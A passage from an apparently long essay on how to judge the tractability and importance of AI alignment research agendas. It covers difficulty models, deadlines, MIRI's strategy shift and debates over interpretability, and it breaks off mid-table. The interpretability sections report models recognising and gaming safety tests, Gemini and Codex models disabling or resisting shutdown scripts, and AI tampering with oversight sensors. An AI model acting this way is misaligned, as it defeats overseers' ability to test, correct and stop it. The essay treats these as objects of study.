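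Hendrycks and Woodside chose directions that suit experimental machine-learning research and that researchers can pursue without making AI more capable. They did not score the problem of systems that acquire their own goals during training, because they thought AI would have to advance before it became tractable. The scores therefore leave out most distant agendas, and an assessor needs another way to estimate their tractability.

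### Problems of unknown difficulty

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as writing down a concrete description of human values. He contrasts these with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but whose cost people could estimate fairly well.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, measured in resources. The problem remains completely unsolved until people have spent D on it, and then it is completely solved. Since nobody knows D, he suggests describing it with a log-uniform probability distribution, which makes D as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000.

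Let L be the smallest plausible difficulty and U the largest. The natural logarithm of D is then equally likely to fall anywhere between ln L and ln U, a distance of ln(U/L). The chance that x units of effort are enough is the share of this distance that lies below ln x:

P(D ≤ x) = ln(x/L) ÷ ln(U/L)

To find the chance that raising effort from x to y makes the difference, we subtract the chance of success at x from the chance of success at y:

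P(x < D ≤ y) = ln(y/L) ÷ ln(U/L) − ln(x/L) ÷ ln(U/L) = ln(y/x) ÷ ln(U/L)

Suppose L is 100 researcher-years and U is 1,000,000. Before anyone starts work, the chance that raising effort from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years solves the problem is ln 2 ÷ ln 10,000 = 0.693 ÷ 9.21, or about 7.5%. If people have already spent 1,000 researcher-years and failed, they know D is above 1,000. The chance of getting that far without success was 75%, so the chance that the next 1,000 researcher-years succeed is 7.5% ÷ 75%, or about 10%.

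Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep uncertainty is that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. The example passes because each tenfold range has a 25% chance.

Judged in advance, every doubling of effort has the same 7.5% chance of success, but going from 100,000 to 200,000 researcher-years takes a hundred times as much work as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If ten researchers spend ten years on a problem that has already absorbed 1,000 researcher-years, their chance of solving it is ln(1.1) ÷ ln(1,000), or about 1.4%.

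A single best guess of the difficulty can make extra effort look less or more valuable than it is. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 10,000 researcher-years. Someone who treated that as the true difficulty would think that going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years achieved nothing and that going from 8,000 to 12,000 guaranteed success. Under the model, the first increase raises the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points and the second raises it by 4.4.

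The result depends on U, the upper limit on the problem's difficulty, which is mostly a guess. If a problem is still unsolved after 1,000 researcher-years, doubling the total effort has about a 30% chance of solving it if U is 10,000 and about a 6% chance if U is 100 million. An assessor who can't set an upper limit could use a Pareto distribution instead, in which the next unit of effort succeeds with probability α/z after z units without success. She would have to estimate α, which controls how likely extreme difficulties are, perhaps from a broad range of solved problems. In the log-uniform model, the probability is 1 ÷ (z × ln(U/z)), so in both models the chance that one more researcher-year succeeds is roughly inversely proportional to the work already done.

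Cotton-Barratt describes cases where the log-uniform curve fits poorly. If part of the job is routine and certain to take 1,000 units of effort, less effort than that can't solve the problem. If people know a slow method that would take 100,000 units, the only uncertainty is whether a quicker one exists. He also warns against judging a whole problem by its first few parts, since one part may contain nearly all the difficulty. The model also ignores partial success, so it best suits all-or-nothing problems.

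In another essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that the value of extra work depends on what would happen without it. If other people will reach 2,000 researcher-years in a few years anyway, paying for that work now mainly gets the solution sooner. Whether this matters depends largely on when people need it.

### Kwa's hundredfold range

Thomas Kwa argues that the problems people seriously consider differ in tractability by a factor of about 100 at most. He defines tractability as the expected share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, and takes 10% as a baseline. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than that, and such opportunities are rare. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve 1%, so people would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to solve 10%. Kwa thinks that with a thousand times the resources,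 humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis. Most problems should therefore be within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction.

The log-uniform model helps explain this result because, in it, the value of a doubling is ln 2 ÷ ln(U/L), which falls slowly as the range widens. The value is 7.5% when U is ten thousand times L and 3% when U is ten billion times L. It would fall to 1% only if we were unsure of the difficulty by a factor of about 10³⁰.

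If Kwa is right, anyone who dismisses a very important problem as a thousand times less tractable than the alternatives needs a specific reason to believe that it is. His argument assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. It also assumes that the goal is possible and that researchers have some way to approach it. Kwa cites the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, because nobody had a way to start.

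Doubling a very small budget may achieve nothing. When COVID-19 emerged, increasing a budget from $1 million to $2 million would have left almost no chance of developing a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people.

Some grand agendas may be impossible, and we can add this to the model. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that no amount of work would succeed, and otherwise keeps the range from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. If the problem is still unsolved after 1,000 researcher-years, the chance that it is impossible rises to 57%, and the next doubling of effort has a 4.3% chance of success instead of 10%. That is still well within Kwa's range. If she starts out 99% sure that the goal is impossible, the next doubling has less than a 0.1% chance, which is far outside the range. So a vague suspicion that an important agenda is impossible is a weak reason to abandon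 it.

The lack of a research approach is harder to quantify. When even an agenda's founder can't name the next step, a funder who doubles its budget may just pay more people to look for one.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

In both the log-uniform model and Kwa's argument, researcher-years are interchangeable, so a thousand people working for one year achieve as much as ten people working for a hundred years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why research often doesn't work this way. A country that doubles its land, labour and machinery can at least double its output, but a second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

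Nate Soares of MIRI applies this point to alignment in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He supposes that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work, which extra staff can't shorten.

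The whole job therefore takes at least 25 years. Thirty-six people would also need 25 years to finish the parallel part (900 ÷ 36), so hiring more would not finish the job sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Soares argues that research which completes the whole parallel part but brings AGI two years closer does more harm than good, because it leaves 24 years for the remaining work, which takes 25. He uses this to criticise alignment researchers who justify work that makes AI more capable by saying it helps alignment more.

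Soares expects work close to observing current systems to divide easily, since many people can make observations at once. Work that needs new theory or concepts is more sequential, and in the worst case may have to wait for a generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats his historical examples, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, and calls for ways to divide such work among people.

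The 25-year figure is invented, and several people who replied to Soares questioned how well the picture fits. One objection is that his examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering is much easier to divide, as wartime technology projects showed. The response was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that many engineers could help once somebody had worked out how to solve it in principle. Another objection is that people may not know which work is sequential until they have done some of the parallel work.

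A more serious objection is that some sequential research may need better AI systems to study. According to one reply, the features inside small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those in much larger networks trained on photographs mostly make sense. If this holds for other systems, slowing AI down would also delay some of the research it is meant to help. Researchers also disagree about the basic claim. According to *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky has said several times that safety research is harder to do in parallel than AI research in general, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject this.

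An assessor can at least ask a team which of its steps depend on earlier ones and how long the longest chain of dependent steps is. For an agenda in agent foundations, that length may matter more than how many researchers could work on the agenda.

### Adding the deadline

A result that arrives too late does not reduce the risk, so we should multiply an agenda's chance of success by the chance that it finishes before people need its results. This simplifies by treating the two chances as independent, since a discovery that speeds up alignment research may also speed up AI.

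A hypothetical agenda starts in 2026, takes ten years, and has a 10% chance of producing 100 units of good if it gets all ten. The alternative is a two-year project with a 50% chance of producing 8 units. The table uses two made-up forecasts of when AI will be powerful enough for the results to matter. The fast forecast gives a 50% chance by 2030, and the slow one gives a 50% chance by 2050. Both assume that, until such AI arrives, its chance of arriving is the same each year, so the chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years until the forecast's 50% date.

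| | Fast forecast (m = 4) | Slow forecast (m = 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ten-year agenda finishes in time | 18% | 75% |
| Expected value of the ten-year agenda | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Chance that the two-year project finishes in time | 71% | 94% |
| Expected value of the two-year project | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The short project is better if the fast forecast is right, and the long agenda is about twice as good if the slow one is. A funder can therefore agree with the team about everything in the research and still reject the long agenda because they believe the fast forecast.

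Developers also need time to adopt a result. If adoption takes three years, the agenda's results come into use after 13 years, and their chance of being in time falls to about 11% on the fast forecast and 69% on the slow one. Setting adoption time aside, if more staff could shorten the work from ten years to five, the chance of finishing in time on the fast forecast would rise from 18% to 42%. The agenda would then be worth 4.2 units, more than the short project, at least before counting the cost of the extra staff. Soares's distinction matters most here, because extra funding can shorten the schedule only if the work can be divided among more people.

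A short deadline also makes some work more valuable. Suppose a field has already spent 1,000 researcher-years on a problem without success and will add 500 a year, bringing the total to 3,000 by 2030 and 13,000 by 2050. In the log-uniform model, an extra 100 researcher-years raises the chance of solving the problem by the deadline by about 0.47 percentage points if the deadline is 2030 and about 0.11 if it is 2050, because others will have done less work on the problem by 2030. This is a reason to prepare for early arrival even if it is less likely, but only with work that can be finished in time.

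Forecasts of AI progress and estimates of how hard alignment is need regular revision. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that many industry insiders expected AI to match people in every cognitive domain before the end of the decade, and that alignment might not be solvable by then. She recommends that any government project to build AGI keep forecasting whether it will solve alignment first, using indicators chosen in advance. Continued difficulty in preventing deception or reward hacking would suggest that alignment is hard, while methods that keep working reliably as models grow would suggest the opposite.

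### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI, for example, changed course because of such a judgement. After its work on agent foundations, it began a more engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. By December 2020, Soares had concluded that this push had "largely failed". In January 2024, MIRI announced that it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It said it would probably prioritise policy and public communication over research, though it would continue some technical work.

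MIRI's own timelines were short. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers gave a date for AGI. The median was nine years away, and the mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52. On the median forecast, a ten-year agenda would have had slightly less than an even chance of finishing before AGI arrived. MIRI was also pessimistic because it thought most of the field was working on topics that had little to do with the main difficulties.

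MIRI thought policy was also very unlikely to succeed, but judged every other plan it knew of to be worse. Politicians and the public took the risk more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. An international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI would also give researchers more time, and MIRI doubted that technical work would pay off without it. In terms of the calculation above, MIRI shifted its effort from raising the chance that research succeeds to raising the chance that it finishes in time.

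By December 2024, MIRI was describing an extinction-level catastrophe as "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research, though it still supported some alignment work. It projected spending $5.6 million in 2024, still within the range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million that it had spent each year from 2019 to 2023, and it wanted to hire more communications specialists and technical governance researchers.

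Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the change. She wrote in the January announcement that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as research on safety standards, and expected persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than new laws in the next one to three years.

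A reader of the announcement disputed the pessimism about research itself. The reader argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that conceptual breakthroughs often look sudden from outside. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium thought to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

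The log-uniform model gives this objection some support. If 15 people had each worked for ten years, they would have spent 150 researcher-years. Under the earlier range of 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, they would have had only about a 4% chance of success, so we would learn very little from their failure about how hard the problem is. Their failure would be stronger evidence against an estimate that alignment would take a few hundred researcher-years at most. However, if the remaining work has to happen in sequence, recruiting many more people with new ideas would improve the odds of finding the right approach, but there might still not be enough time to complete it.

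## Weighing ease of progress against importance

An assessor who looks for measurable progress will tend to choose problems on which progress is easy to measure. People call this mistake the streetlight effect, after an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Even with the three-factor formula, which multiplies tractability by importance, tractability tends to decide when funders can observe progress but only argue about importance. They can see within months whether a project is producing results, whereas its importance may depend on an argument about systems that don't exist yet.

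### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024, John Wentworth published a "postmortem" of alignment research called *The Field of AI Alignment*. He had hoped that researchers would settle on shared methods and then progress much faster, but he now thought that hope was "basically dead" because most of them worked on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He took this focus on easy problems as given, referred readers to earlier essays, and tried to explain how it had come about.

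His main explanation is selection. He imagines that Alice, a new researcher, spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its overseers can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, concludes that she has no way to approach it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same amount of time on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, but it is very hard to measure whether they make human survival more likely.

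Suppose 100 researchers start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. In each funding round, 10% of those working on the hard problem and 80% of those working on the easy one get results, and funders renew only the researchers who do. After two rounds, one person still works on the hard problem and 64 work on the easy one. This would happen whichever problem mattered more, and Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. So a topic's popularity is only weak evidence about whether it is important.

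Wentworth thinks selection also affects AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes racing is incompatible with alignment, while the other holds views that could barely justify it. The company adopts the convenient view, in a version that favors racing even more.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation for why individual newcomers drift towards easy problems, which selection doesn't explain. Carol, who is also studying ELK, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect the problem, and trial and error would stop working. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and "flinches away" to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by adding an assumption that removes the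 difficulty, calling her work marginal progress, or hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she just doesn't consider whether her work helps.

His remedy is to recruit people who can make progress on the hard problems. He blames the shortage of such people on the field's dependence on student clubs in the effective altruism movement, which he thinks mostly attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He puts the necessary skill at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, because physicists who understand the hard problems tend to see ways to approach them. He also wants these recruits to form a largely separate community, so that they reward each other for work on the core problems.

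This remedy rests on his own experience, including the people he met at ILIAD, a theory conference. One reviewer of the post replied that he had misjudged the technical background of researchers in MATS, a training programme for the field, and that "recruit smarter people" was not an insightful proposal. Researchers can also think they see a way to make progress and be mistaken. And the selection story assumes Alice was right to leave, although a few months without progress are almost no evidence about a problem that might take thousands of researcher-years.

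### Soares on the hard part

Critics who say that researchers are working on the wrong problems need some idea of which problems are the right ones. In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), Soares describes what he considers a central difficulty, the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will extend far beyond the situations it was trained on, while the good behaviour it learned in training will not. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced humans clever enough to invent birth control.

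Soares asks what each research plan would do about this. One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so people could ask them whether they are plotting anything. He objects that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen goal. Researchers couldn't reliably aim a system even at filling the universe with diamonds, which is a simpler goal than truthfulness because a diamond is just carbon atoms in a lattice.

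Another plan is to train a decoder alongside the AI system to reveal what the system knows. Soares fears that the decoder would fail once the system invented new concepts, much as a tool for reading an animal's visual cortex would be little use for reading a mathematician's thoughts about topology. If the decoder became as capable as the system, people would need a way to keep the decoder honest. He thinks better of Wentworth's natural abstraction agenda because, although he doubts it will work, success would solve a big part of the problem.

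He concludes that alignment may be only "normally hard" and that the danger is "death by problem not assailed". He would be more hopeful if a hundred largely independent agendas aimed at the core problem, even if he expected each to fail.

Most of the dialogues in the essay are invented, and Soares warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the plans, but his exchange with Stuart Armstrong is real. Armstrong's team studied image classifiers trained on pictures of faces with words written on them, where the word always matched the expression. The team then tested the classifier on mismatched pictures, such as a smiling face with SAD written on it. The classifier had to detect that two different rules fitted its training data and refer the choice between them to a person. Armstrong hoped to extend this to more capable systems, so that their goals would update as their understanding grew.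 Soares thought the tool was worth having but helped little with understanding how to aim a powerful system in the first place. Armstrong had turned to toy experiments because he believed that years of philosophy and mathematics on the question had gone as far as they could, at least for now, and that experiments would produce the next theoretical insights.

Armstrong and Soares both want an AI's alignment to carry over to new situations when its capabilities do. They disagree about whether a classifier that confuses faces with words has enough in common with that problem for researchers to learn from it.

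### Feedback and stepping stones

Hendrycks and Woodside defend tractable work in their 2022 series on pragmatic AI safety. They criticise research that begins by assuming a superintelligence and asks how to prove it safe. Nobody knows what kind of system that will be, so researchers get very little feedback on whether they are making progress. Hendrycks and Woodside prefer to study "microcosms", systems that exist now or will soon and that contain a small version of a later problem. They concede that the relevance of such work to catastrophe is harder to see, but think the faster feedback outweighs this.

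One recommendation is to work at the "edge of chaos", where a problem is clear enough for researchers to make progress but they haven't yet found all the easy results. For example, a researcher might invent a measure for something that people could previously only discuss. This differs from choosing the easiest task, since a crowded benchmark with nothing left to discover would also be a poor choice.

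Theory can go wrong for a long time without feedback. Hendrycks and Woodside mention Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before someone found a flaw. Mathematicians at least agreed on what makes a proof valid, while alignment theorists often have no comparable standard for whether a concept describes real AI systems.

Hendrycks and Woodside also object to reasoning about AI "in the limit". An infinitely capable attacker would defeat every defence, but defenders will have AI too, so the outcome depends on the gap in capability between the two sides. This is a good reason not to dismiss safeguards just because they are imperfect. It is a weaker reply to Soares, because people would first have to keep the defending systems aligned. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves treat collusion between AI systems as a serious concern.

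In the comments on the postmortem, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued that work on an easy problem can be progress on a hard one without looking like it. Some language researchers had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers with no real understanding. The networks did have many of the weaknesses these critics described, but scaling them up produced far more progress than the critics expected. Gao thought that at least 90% of papers at a major machine-learning conference contributed nothing towards AGI, yet the field advanced very quickly.

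Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but replied that in alignment the most successful ideas were poor too. He proposed asking whether a result would still be relevant after researchers had solved the rest of the problem, given that solving it might change many things unpredictably. Gao answered that nobody could have applied this test reliably when GPT-2 came out in 2019. It was unclear then whether GPT-2, which wrote amusing stories about unicorns, was a step towards general intelligence or a curiosity.

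Gao's example shows that a task that looks shallow can still be a stepping stone, but he chose a case that succeeded, so it doesn't show that any particular easy task is one. The choice between an easy task and a hard one depends heavily on how likely the easy one is to lead to a solution. Suppose one project has a 2% chance of solving the hard part directly, and another needs the same resources and has an 80% chance of completing an easier task. The easier project is the better choice if its success has more than a 2.5% chance of leading to a solution, because 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02. If that chance is only 0.1%, the direct attempt is 25 times as likely to solve the hard part. Bob can demonstrate the 80%, but he can only guess how likely the easier task is to lead to a solution, and he has reasons to guess high.

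Critics also have to guess at importance. Gao listed four kinds of empirical work he considered promising, including scalable oversight and deliberately building models with dangerous traits to study them. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, though he made an exception for one theoretical approach to how networks generalise. Another commenter didn't see how oversight could be useless to anyone planning to delegate alignment research to AI. A third complained that critics repeat the same high-level objection instead of engaging with the papers, whose authors are often willing to discuss how their work could fail. Wentworth expected such engagement to produce almost no useful research. He may be right, but an assessor can't check his judgment without knowing how he reached it.

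Soares's theory doesn't predict much more advance warning of the sharp left turn than people already had in 2022. If he is right, good results on current models are weak evidence of safety, and researchers who wait for experiments to reveal the problem will wait too long. But the lack of warning also makes his theory hard to test, so someone who doubts it has few ways to find out if they are wrong.

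### Two visions of interpretability

Wentworth and Gao agreed that interpretability might eventually reach the core problems, though Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as much time as seemed available. Soares thought it could solve the hard part by itself only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the system's design let people aim it at a concept of their choosing, and people understood the system deeply enough to do so. He was sceptical of all three conditions but strongly supported the research, expecting it to strengthen some other plan.

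In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda had also told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead. The team was disappointed with progress, including its own work on sparse autoencoders, which it had decided to deprioritise. Sparse autoencoders separate a network's activity into concepts. Meanwhile, newer models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested.

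The team now starts with a theory of change and picks a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal on the way to AGI going well. They then choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. A proxy is good enough if success on it would make them believe they were closer to the North Star. They warn that researchers can overfit to a proxy. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on the proxy but miss strategic deception.

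The main example from Nanda's team is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda's team thinks it unlikely that the subtraction itself caused the misbehaviour, but considers this important to check.

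However, Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they made the model believe it was in real use, not by choosing a proxy task. They then tried it. Lindsey told Nanda's team that he finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not particularly so during the research. The example is therefore good evidence for testing insights against behaviour, but weaker evidence for choosing the test in advance.

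Richard Ngo objected in the comments that people can rarely give a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs beforehand. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could know that in advance. Ngo prefers scientific work partly because, if it succeeds, people will know beforehand that it has. He thinks the alternative depends on luck.

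Shah was surprised to learn that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah reasoned that if the outcome could go either way, many modest measures should improve the odds. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain has more reason to look for a breakthrough. A researcher's choice of what to work on therefore depends on how difficult they think alignment is overall, as well as on how much progress each method has made.

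Gao defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a few days after Nanda's announcement. He compared testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead a programmer. A proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding might also stay useful for later models, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of what would break it.

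Gao also rejects the assumption that only pragmatic work gets good feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a network by replacing part of the network's activity with what the explanation predicts and checking whether the network still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao sees this as room for progress. But the strongest tests can't measure progress while every technique scores zero, so the case for tractability depends on the weaker tests.

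Progress there is substantial. A 2022 paper explained how a model performs one simple language task with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which have 64 channels each and more than 1,500 in total. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models to be interpretable, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao expects the method could be extended to existing models, and he hopes to reach an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

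One commenter replied that full human understanding is unattainable, since a model absorbs far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Also, when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes it harder to find out what each part does. The commenter asked how Gao's approach would differ from the pragmatic one if he settled for partial understanding. Another commenter thought Gao's approach could still achieve more in the end. If developers use a warning signal to correct a model, they give it an incentive to hide whatever the signal detects, but deeper understanding might help them correct the cause instead.

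Partial understanding has already had practical uses. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples, including a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers, which its inventors used to build a state-of-the-art classifier. But several of these uses made AI more capable, which is not what either side most wants from interpretability.

### Amodei's 2027 target and the evidence since

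In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a deadline that could help settle the dispute. He wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years it would become a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems. Yet he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those forecasts, that diagnostic ability could come years too late, and he proposed export controls on chips partly to gain one or two years.

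Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case it had found at most 3%. Anthropic had also run an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Measuring what share of problems a tool detects requires knowing what the problems are, so experiments like this could make the 2027 target testable. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

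The 2027 date has not yet arrived, and evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (January 2026) acknowledges that not all the concepts sparse autoencoders find are interpretable or useful, which fits Nanda's disappointment. It also cautions that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what happens inside it, and calls for deeper checks of the mechanism.

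That caution applies to a method Nanda's team uses. They investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They guessed from its written reasoning that the model was confused about whether to finish its task first. They tested the guess by telling it that shutdown took absolute priority, and it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction. So an explanation that passes a good test on one model may not hold for another.

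Very small networks were also far from fully understood. A January 2026 post that cites *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes models with fewer than 1,500 parameters as still uninterpreted, whereas GPT-1 had about 117 million.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that work on proxy tasks will gradually displace work aimed at understanding. Interpretability tools take extra effort, but researchers judge them against simpler methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever scores best on the metric. This is Wentworth's selection model applied to the pragmatists. Yogesh also criticises tools that describe a network's activity in words, because they can invent the thoughts they are meant to reveal.

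So far, Nanda's team has the better evidence about what helps with current models, and Gao has shown that ambitious work can make measurable progress too. But none of these results shows whether the tools would still work after the kind of change Soares expects.

### Connecting an easy task to the hard part

An assessor can reduce the risk of streetlighting by asking a team to name the hard part before they describe their project. For example, the team might say, "Our methods for detecting deception may stop working on a model much more capable than those we tested," which is specific enough to dispute. The team should then explain what success on their task would change about the hard part, and what they would learn if their method had no effect (a null result). The table applies these questions to four tasks, taking the hard part to be that safety methods may fail as systems become more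 capable.

| Easy task | What success would change | What a null result would teach |
|---|---|---|
| Train an image classifier to ask about ambiguous pictures | Little by itself. A powerful system might ask for guidance and not follow it. | If the method fails even on simple pictures, it is unlikely to work on complex goals. |
| Stop a current model from recognising tests | People could trust tests of later models more, if the method carries over. | If the method worked on earlier models, it may weaken as models improve. |
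| Find a goal that another team planted in a model | The tools would have worked at least once where somebody knew the answer. | Nobody should rely on these tools to declare a model free of hidden goals. |
| Fully explain a very small model | Researchers would have a standard for judging quicker methods. | Little, unless the team fixed the effort and the measure of success in advance. |

A small change can often tie a task more closely to the hard part of the problem. A team could develop a detector on one model, then test it unchanged on several stronger ones. They would learn more from the trend than from a high score on the original model. Nanda's team also suggests that researchers imitate the problem of supervising a superhuman system by showing a model's outputs only to a weaker model and not reading them themselves.

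One sign that a team is streetlighting, or working on what is easy rather than what is important, is that its scores improve year after year while its answer about the hard part stays the same. Another is that nobody has tried to remove an assumption introduced to make the problem manageable, such as trustworthy sensors. The team may also give a new reason for the project each time a critic refutes the old one, though a single change could just mean that the team listened.

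Unfalsifiable theory has different warning signs. Slow progress never counts against it, as with the 2014 claim for agent foundations, and its supporters make predictions only about systems that nobody can yet build. They may also attribute disagreement to their critics' psychology. Wentworth's account of flinching has this weakness, because he expects people who flinch to find a new rationalisation whenever they lose an argument, so a researcher can't clear herself by giving a good reason. A theorist can avoid the problem by deriving at least one consequence that someone could check now, in a proof or an existing network, and saying which result would make them give up the idea.

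## Using large engineering projects as a guide

Supporters of a distant goal often point to projects that reached one, especially the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* noted in about 2019 that calls for a similar crash programme in AI were already common. If the comparison holds, an agenda with no clear next step may mainly need money and good management. If it doesn't, a crash programme might hire thousands of people before anyone knows what they should build.

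Members of the US Congress faced a similar question about energy. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) compared the two projects with the energy research the government funded after the oil crises of the 1970s. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion and Apollo cost $98 billion. By 2008 the energy programmes had cost $118 billion, almost as much as the two projects combined, yet people generally considered them less successful.

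The government spent less per year on the energy programmes, about $3 billion on average, though from 1975 to 1980 it spent about $7 billion a year, which matched Apollo's average. Stine describes two other differences that extra money would not have removed. The bomb and Moon projects each had a single goal, whereas the energy programmes had to diversify supplies, produce technology that companies could sell, and protect the environment, aims that sometimes conflicted. The government was also the customer for its own bombs and rockets, while private companies had to want the new energy technology. AI safety resembles energy on both points, since people disagree about the goal and private developers have to adopt the results.

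Naming a program after a famous engineering project doesn't help it. In 2009, the US House of Representatives voted 256 to 172 against a "New Manhattan Project" for energy, which had seven goals, ranging from energy-efficient buildings to nuclear fusion.

### Five questions about a past project

Before borrowing a lesson from a past project, an assessor can ask five questions about it:

1. Did people know the basic science at the start?
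2. Could everyone see whether the project had succeeded?
3. Could engineers test the parts separately?
4. Could the project survive a failure and try again?
5. Did one authority control the work?

The table below gives the record of five large projects. The figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from Stine.

| Project | Dates | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion at the time | Two types of working bomb by August 1945 |
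| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $19.4 billion at the time | Six Moon landings, the first in July 1969 |
| Human Genome Project, which read the sequence of human DNA | 1990–2003 | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against an estimate of $3 billion | About 92% of the sequence, two years early. Other researchers filled most of the gaps by 2022. |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France | 2006 to the present | More than €20 billion, against an early estimate of about €5 billion | Unfinished. The first experiments, once due in 2016, slipped to 2034 in a schedule announced in 2024. |
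| The US "war on cancer" | 1971 to the present | Well over $100 billion | No general cure. The US death rate from cancer rose until 1991, then fell by about a third. |

The answers to the five questions vary a great deal.

| Question | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Human Genome Project | ITER | War on cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
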